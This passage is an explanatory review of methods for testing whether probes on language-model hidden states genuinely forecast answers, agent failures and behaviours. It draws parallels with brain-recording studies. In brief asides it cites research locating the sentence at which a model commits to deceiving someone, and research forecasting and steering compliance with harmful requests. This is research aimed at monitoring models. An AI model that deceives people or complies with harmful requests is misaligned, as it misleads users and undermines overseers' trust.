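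As the count goes forward, short solutions finish and drop out. Only 566 of the 1,500 were still running at token 512, and these were mostly solutions to hard problems. David attributes the accompanying decline in the probe's AUC to this changing mix of problems rather than to the model losing confidence, since the probe's accuracy stayed nearly constant within each difficulty group. The AUC of a forecaster who knew only each problem's difficulty group would fall even more steeply, from 0.77 at the start to 0.5 once only hard problems were left, even if nothing changed inside the model.

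This dropout is less harmful than selecting trials by how they end. Someone watching live at token 256 also knows that the model is still reasoning, so the probe's accuracy there fairly measures how well it can forecast the remaining runs. But the whole curve doesn't show the history of a typical run, because its early and late points come from different problems. David also checked solutions that ran long and found that their early AUC was still above 0.84, although nobody could have known at token four which solutions those would be.

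The length limit raises a more serious doubt. David cut solutions off at 512 tokens, so the 566 that reached the limit may have had no final answer. If he counted them as wrong, they would make up most of the roughly 620 wrong answers, and the probe would largely be predicting which solutions would be too long.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) found this problem in his own data. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6 percent of a small model's answers to school mathematics problems counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2 percent of the answers he could parse counted as correct.

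He also found two mistakes in where he had cut the text. On logic puzzles, his probe read everything up to the final-answer line, but 56 percent of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then. On the mathematics problems, he had cut the text at that line or at the first appearance of the correct number, whichever came first, to keep the number out of the probe's input. The cutoff therefore depended on the label that the probe was supposed to predict, because a solution that reached the correct number was usually cut just before it, while one that never did ran on to the final line.

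Kirin then repeated the logic test using only the first 48 tokens of reasoning from runs that had not yet stated an answer. The probe predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in the tokens it wrote. But on 1,164 further questions, that confidence plus a few simple facts about the question predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states.

Comparing two answers to the same question rules out the question's difficulty as an explanation. In 73 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the probe scored the correct one higher 74 percent of the time. The effect was strongest when the incorrect run was going to state its answer first, so the probe may partly have detected how soon the model would answer. A language model that read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so much of the signal was also visible in the text. *When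 Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) similarly reports that ten simple features of a model's written answers predict as well as probes or better.

### Easy questions and hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, reasoned through multiple-choice questions. At each point in the reasoning, they tried to find the final answer in three ways: by using a probe, by cutting off the reasoning and making the model answer, and by asking another language model whether the text so far indicated an answer.

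On MMLU questions, most of which test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, well before the text revealed the answer. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, because the model keeps writing as though it were undecided. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started close to chance and improved gradually. The probe had to weigh all the tokens so far, since probes that read a single token did little better than chance.

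Their curves plot accuracy against the share of the reasoning completed, which is unknown until the reasoning ends. But they also tested the probe in a way that works live, by ending the reasoning as soon as the probe's confidence reached a set threshold. With a threshold of 95 percent on MMLU, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 68 percent shorter and the answers kept 97 percent of their original accuracy. With a threshold of 80 percent on GPQA-Diamond, the reasoning was half as long and the answers again kept 97 percent of their accuracy. The probe had no information about when the reasoning would end, so this is good evidence of prediction.

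A confident forecast can still be wrong because the model later changes its answer. One question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1 first applied the rules of Python 2, and the probe became about 90 percent confident in the answer those rules give. At the 38th step, the model identified the version as Python 3, and both its text and the probe switched to another answer. In 215 of 522 MMLU runs, the probe started at 90 percent or higher and never fell below it. These runs are the best candidates for an early commitment, but nobody can tell at the start of a run whether the probe will stay that confident.

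Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found that the answer became decodable latest on tasks that a model can't do in one go. In one of their 12 tasks, the model works out whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. When the model had checked all but the last item, a probe assigned the final answer a probability of about 51 percent, no better than chance. After the last item, the probability was 94 percent for one model and 97 percent for another.

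On questions about common sense and general knowledge, Xu and colleagues could partly decode the answer from the first few tokens. But this early signal was less accurate than the answers the model gave when they told it not to reason. They describe the signal as a vague impression of the answer rather than a plan for reaching it.

They also tried to predict how long the reasoning would be. This worked well on the counting task, but only because a longer list takes longer to count and the list is in the model's input. It worked poorly on a task where the length of the input doesn't indicate how many steps the solution takes.

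The results from Cox, Boppana, Xu and their colleagues are consistent with each other. A probe can read the answer early mainly when the model could have answered without reasoning. The probe may be detecting the answer the model would give if someone interrupted it, which predicts the final answer well as long as the reasoning doesn't change it.

Hidden states can also contain information that the model fails to use. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a model on matching brackets. A probe decoded the number of open brackets with 82 percent accuracy, yet the model got every answer wrong.

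### How far the parallel with brain recordings goes

Decoding a language model's answer most resembles decoding a button press when researchers count back from the answer. Like the button-press classifiers, a probe trained only on moments just before the answer lacks counterexamples, because its training data include no cases where the model names a candidate and then moves on. If someone ran it live, it might classify every mention of a candidate as the answer. The moments before a wrong candidate serve as a matched no-event control, because the model is about to write a name then too, but not its answer.

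The parallel does not hold when researchers use a fixed point in the prompt. The random walker's lights flashed only rarely, whereas a language model answers nearly every question, and the question stays in the text it reads at every token. If a probe at the end of the prompt predicts answers to new questions better than chance, the hidden states must contain predictive information, although all of it may come from the question.

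No one seems to have built a language-model counterpart of the random walk, in which a probe decodes the coming answer from hidden states that provably contain no information about it. The puzzles with several candidates come closest, because a probe couldn't read the answer sixteen tokens before it appeared and could read it easily one token before. But the failure at sixteen tokens doesn't prove that the hidden states contained no information about the answer, and the information at one token is real, even if it is only about the next word.

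Researchers also have far better access to a language model than to a brain. They can record every hidden state without noise and restart the model from any point. If the model always picks its most probable next token, the same prompt produces the same text every time, so researchers can predict the answer perfectly by running the model once beforehand. The prompt determines the answer, but the model may still have to compute it. Zhang and colleagues point out that restarting such a model halfway through its reasoning will always lead to the same answer, which doesn't show when the model committed to it.

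## How can a study test for prediction?

An accuracy curve shows only that activity before an event differs between outcomes. The tests below can show whether the activity also predicts the event. Researchers can run the early ones in any study, but the last two need control over the system, which is easy to get with a language model and hard with a brain.

### Say what is being forecast

A forecast needs a named event, a horizon (how far ahead it extends) and a list of what the forecaster knows. The claim that "brain activity predicts choices" specifies none of these. A study could instead ask whether a person will press the left button in the next two seconds, given the EEG so far and the time since the last press. The answer to that question can be no. The information in a forecast has two parts, whether an event is coming and which one it will be, so researchers should also say which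 part they are testing.

*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) separates what a language model will do in its current run from the distribution of what it would do if someone ran it again. If a model refuses a request in seven runs out of ten, a forecast of 70 percent is exactly right about the distribution, but it doesn't show whether the model will refuse in the current run.

Researchers should fix the horizon before they look at the results. If the activity holds no information about the choice and they test 20 independent horizons, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass a 5 percent significance threshold. Naming the target determines which recordings could prove the claim wrong, though it isn't itself a test.

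### Count the false alarms

Next, researchers should fix the classifier's settings and alarm threshold, then run it over an entire new recording, including the stretches where nothing happens. A left-right classifier first needs a "no press" category, which researchers could train on epochs like the automatic trials in the slideshow experiment.

Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of events, gives a false alarm in 5 percent of the windows without one, and events occur in 1 percent of windows:

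| | Windows | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Event follows | 100 | 90 |
| No event follows | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15 percent, are correct. If each window lasts one second, the detector gives about 178 false alarms and 32 correct ones an hour. On a test set with equal numbers of event and no-event windows, the same detector would be 92.5 percent accurate, and 95 percent of its alarms would be correct.

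The detector still does better than chance, since 15 percent of its alarms are right, compared with 1 percent for alarms sounded at random. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a false alarm does. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent.

The count also depends on choices that researchers should make in advance. One slow fluctuation can set off ten alarms in a row, so they have to decide whether to count that as one false alarm or ten. They also have to decide how soon the event must follow an alarm for the alarm to count as correct.

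A detector can pass this test if, for example, it has merely learned that presses come about every 20 seconds. False alarms count against a detector, but some of those in the wrist-movement experiment came when people were thinking about moving, and counting alarms doesn't distinguish these from plain errors.

### Keep the future out of the data

Someone forecasting live has only past data, but an analysis done afterwards can mix in later data by accident. Filters are a common cause. For example, a simple smoothing filter computes each output as 90 percent of the previous output plus 10 percent of the new measurement. This delays the signal, so analysts often run the filter a second time, from the end of the recording to the beginning. The second pass cancels the delay, but it also mixes later measurements into earlier outputs.

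The second run also spreads the effect of an event to earlier samples. Suppose a signal is 0 until a movement begins and 1 from then on. After the forward run, the output is still 0 before the movement. After the backward run, it is at 6 percent of its full size 20 samples before the movement, 18 percent 10 samples before and 47 percent one sample before. At 100 samples a second, a classifier could detect the movement a tenth of a second before it began.

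Averaging over a window can also mix later data into a forecast. If analysts plot a half-second average at the middle of its window, the value shown 0.2 seconds before a press includes 0.05 seconds of activity from after it. Plotting each value at the end of its window avoids this. To check for later data from any kind of processing, analysts can cut the raw recording at the moment of the forecast and process only the part before the cut. If the forecast changes, the original one used later data.

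Filters that run only forward in time delay the signal, so a real signal can seem to start later than it did. For a claim about early prediction, this error is safer than making the signal seem to start too early.

A language-model study can let information about the future into a prediction through its choice of when to test the predictor. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, studied attempts to predict whether an AI agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps, will fail. They rebuilt a published predictor and tested it a quarter of the way through each run, where its AUC was 0.63. That point can be located only after the run ends, because it depends on the run's final length, which alone predicted failure with an AUC of 0.61. When they instead tested the predictor after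 a fixed number of turns, so that it saw about as much of each run, its AUC was 0.57.

### Compare with forecasts that ignore internal activity

In the button-press studies, a person's last choice predicted the next one nearly two-thirds of the time. A study should therefore compare any forecast from internal activity with forecasts from past choices, elapsed time, the question asked and, for a language model, the text it has written.

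Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give a small example of what can happen otherwise. An agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each and solved the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, although it uses no information about a run except which task it belongs to. Within either task its AUC is 0.5, because every attempt gets the same score.

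The same thing happened on a set of 80,036 real runs, where a score based only on how often the same model failed the same task had an AUC of 0.945. The researchers then trained probes on the hidden states of two models that had each attempted 500 tasks ten times. When they compared only runs of the same task, the average AUC was about 0.51 for both models. They calculate that, for one of the models, they would probably have detected an AUC of 0.554 or more, but they could have missed a weaker signal. In their simulations, stopping failing runs early helped only once the AUC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

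A rule based on length can be equally hard to beat. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) looked for the step at which a wrong solution to a mathematics problem became hopeless. They had the model continue from many points in each solution, 4 to 16 times from each, and found the first step from which the success rate was 10 percent or lower and stayed that low.

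They then trained a probe to find that step from the hidden states of the finished solution. For the smaller of their two models, the probe came within two steps in 46.3 percent of cases. A rule that always guessed a step the same fraction of the way through the solution came that close in 46.9 percent, and the probe did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. For the larger model, a different kind of probe scored 40.5 or 42.9 percent, depending on its inputs, compared with 50.3 percent for the rule.

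Both the probe and the rule used the finished solution, so neither was forecasting. The hidden states may also hold more information than the probes found. The average of five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points in one of two training set-ups, and the labels are noisy because they are based on so few continuations. Still, a reader who saw only the probe's 46.3 percent, without the length rule's result, could easily have taken it as evidence that the model detects when its reasoning fails.

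Baselines also come close on the easier question of whether an answer is right:

- Subhnil and colleagues predicted correctness from hidden states with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 from eleven features of the written solution, such as how often the model checked its work. They had decided beforehand that only a lead of 0.05 would count.
- In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, hidden states improved accuracy by 2.4 percentage points over the best baseline built from the question, less than the variation between rounds of cross-validation.
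- *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports a probe for whether a model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics questions. Its AUC was 0.033 higher than that of a baseline using the model's own uncertainty, with a 95 percent interval from −0.074 to 0.141.

The most informative comparison is to add internal activity to the best baseline and measure how much prediction improves on new events. In *Confidence Without Cause*, for example, adding hidden states to a combination of the other predictors raised the AUC from 0.705 to 0.772, although the interval for the gain just includes zero.

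Subhnil and colleagues point out that in a language model, the text so far determines the hidden states, so the states can't contain information about the outcome that the text lacks. A probe that beats a text classifier therefore shows only that the model has extracted something the classifier missed, and a better classifier given the same text might do as well as the probe.

### Run the analysis on data without a signal

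Rusconi and Valleriani ran the usual analysis on a walk they built to contain no predictive signal. Researchers can do the same with simulations fitted to their own recordings, to see how much accuracy their analysis produces without such a signal.

One method is to split a recording into its component frequencies, keep the strength of each, shift each in time by a random amount, and add them back together. The new recording changes as slowly as the original, because it has the same autocorrelation, but it is no longer related to the presses. Each frequency needs the same shift at every electrode to preserve the relations between electrodes. If the full analysis still finds accuracy above chance in the new recording, the processing produced it, as happened when subtracting a baseline made late windows look different from early ones.

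This simulation can't reproduce the random walker's accuracy curve, because its presses don't depend on the signal. The walker's position determined which light could flash, but not when. To check for the effect of time-locking, researchers need a second simulation in which each press comes at a random time and the signal's value at that time determines which side is pressed.

Take a signal with a relaxation time of two seconds whose values follow a bell curve. A press is a left press if the signal is below its average at that moment and a right press if it is above. The best accuracy d seconds before the press is

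accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(e^(−d/2)) / π

This gives an accuracy of 71 percent one second before the press, 62 percent two seconds before and 54 percent four seconds before. If presses come 60 seconds apart on average, someone watching live could correctly predict the side of the next one only about 51 percent of the time. If the accuracy measured in a real study stays at or below this curve, a slow signal is enough to explain it. If it is higher, something else is needed to explain it, but that could be an even slower signal rather than an early decision.

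Researchers should also plant a signal to check that their analysis can find one. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues gave their probes a feature that encoded the outcome and got an AUC of 1, while random noise and shuffled labels gave about 0.5. Detecting such an obvious signal shows that the code works, but researchers also have to plant faint signals to learn what the analysis might miss.

### Restart the model from the same point

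Researchers can't return a person's brain to an earlier state and watch what happens again, so they have to pool moments that merely look alike. With a language model that picks its tokens at random, according to their probabilities, they can restart from exactly the same text as often as they like.

*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) defines what this measures. After k steps of reasoning, each possible answer a has a probability

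p_k(a) = P(final answer is a | question and first k steps)

which averages over every way the reasoning could continue. If 95 of 100 continuations from step five end in "yes", the answer is nearly fixed at that point. Unlike a commitment time worked out backward from the answer, this estimate doesn't depend on how the original run ended.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) applied the idea to GPT-3.5, restarting the model at each token. In some responses, a single token raised the model's confidence in its final answer from low to high. *The Point of No Return* (2026) used the same approach to find the sentence at which a model becomes committed to deceiving someone. The study covers about 1.46 million sentences from four models, with 94.1 million continuations, or roughly 64 per sentence.

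*Forking Fast* (2026) warns that noise from a small sample can look like a decision point. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and a new sentence doesn't change that. If each answer's probability is estimated from ten continuations sampled before the sentence and ten sampled after it, the two estimates will still differ by 30 percentage points or more about 26 percent of the time.

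Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) used ten continuations after each sentence in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*. In one example, a model complied with a request 70 percent of the time after a sentence starting "Okay, so I need to" and 40 percent of the time after one starting "Alright, so I need to". They present this as a large effect of a small difference in wording, but a difference between seven and four continuations out of ten could easily be due to chance.

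Ten continuations can also agree when the answer isn't certain. If the answer's true probability were only 74 percent, all ten would still give it about one time in twenty. And an outcome can be certain before the model has computed it, as when a model always picks its most probable next token. Restarting measures how much the existing text determines the outcome, given how the model picks its tokens, but doesn't show whether the answer is already represented inside the model.

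Researchers can train a probe to predict the distribution of a model's answers. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* for a small Llama model answering ten mathematics questions. They measured how far the predicted distribution was from the one they estimated by restarting the model, with 0 as a perfect match. A probe on Llama's own hidden states scored 0.11. A probe on the hidden states of a Gemma model reading the same text scored 0.19, and always predicting the most common answer scored 0.85.

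Most of the information was therefore available to another model reading the text, but Llama's own states contained some additional information. The comparison is well designed, but its data are weak. Gemma was the smaller model, which may explain part of its worse score. The researchers also tested the probes on held-out tokens, and neighbouring tokens tend to have similar distributions, so both scores may be better than they would be on new questions.

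Kortukov and colleagues trained probes on one set of prompts and tested them on another. The probes predicted whether a behaviour, such as complying with a harmful request, was more likely than not, and were right 64 to 91 percent of the time across four models and six behaviours. Probes trained only on finished answers, which already contained the behaviour, were much worse at predicting it from earlier sentences, so a probe that can recognise a behaviour doesn't necessarily predict it. However, the researchers compared their forecasts with random guessing and the average rate, so the results don't show how much of the forecast came from the prompt.

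### Change the activity

A forecast can pass all these tests even if the model never uses the information that the probe reads. Measuring that information more carefully doesn't show whether the model uses it. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compressed hidden states into a small set of codes and calculated the mutual information between the codes before an output and those for later parts of it. The early states shared information with tokens well beyond the next one on tasks that required looking ahead, but mostly with the next token on tasks with only local rules.

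Xu and colleagues found a similar result with probes. Predictions of tokens up to eight places ahead became less accurate with distance, except on tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use their measure only to compare cases, not as a direct measure of planning. Early states and later tokens can share information because both depend on the same prompt.

Ma and Rui (2026) show in *Where's the Plan?* why an intervention is needed. They gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in a word such as "fright", and had them write the second. In the largest model from each of three families, a probe on the hidden state at the line break could predict the rhyming word, which came about eight tokens later. In ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

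The researchers then replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a run that had a different rhyme. Doing this at the best layer switched 63 percent of Gemma-3-27B's second lines to the new rhyme, but almost none of Qwen3-32B's or Llama-3.1-70B's. Those two models switched only when the researchers replaced the state at the last word of the first line, so they apparently use information from that word's position when they produce the rhyme. The 63 percent comes from only five pairs of prompts, with an interval from 48 to 78 percent, but the contrast with the other models is large.

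*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter standard, counting a model as planning only if an internal feature encodes a later word, and suppressing that feature removes the word and changes the words leading up to it. When Gemma-2-2B had to rhyme with "grab it", it ended its line with "habit", but the features for "habit" affected the output only at the last moment. By this standard it had improvised, whereas earlier researchers had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhyme for a similar prompt.

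The same small model did plan in some programming tasks. While writing code to sort pairs by their second element, it had a feature for the "1" that would later select that element. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket early and the "1" never appeared. They excluded cases where the later word was already in the prompt, or where suppressing a feature produced nonsense, because neither would show planning.

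Interventions can also test whether an outcome is still open. Zur and colleagues pushed a model's hidden states toward a chosen answer at different points in its reasoning. On a question about the profit or loss on a book, this worked fairly often until the model wrote the word "loss", and almost never afterwards. Continuations from the same text also switched to a different answer at that word. Pushing worked better at token positions where the chosen answer was already more likely, with a correlation of 0.57.

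In the tool-calling experiment by Esakkiraja and colleagues, the early probe was over 90 percent accurate for all four combinations of model and test, but accuracy fell while the model reasoned. Shifting the hidden states reversed only some of the choices, so the early signal influences the choice but doesn't always determine it.

*Thought Branches* (2025) measures a sentence's importance by replacing it and seeing how the distribution of the model's answers changes. The original idea often reappears a few sentences later, so replacing an important sentence once can make it look unimportant. The paper therefore also measures the effect of keeping the idea out of the whole text.

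Researchers can also test a forecast by acting on it. Kortukov and colleagues had a model write several candidates for each sentence, used a probe to forecast a behaviour from the model's hidden states, and kept the candidate with the highest or lowest forecast. On questions testing for a preference for immediate rewards, one model normally showed that preference 46 percent of the time. Choosing sentences by the forecast raised this to 89 percent or lowered it to 5 percent. The method changes only which text the model continues from, so it doesn't show that the model uses the activity the probe reads. But it does test prediction, because the probe had to make each forecast before the behaviour occurred.
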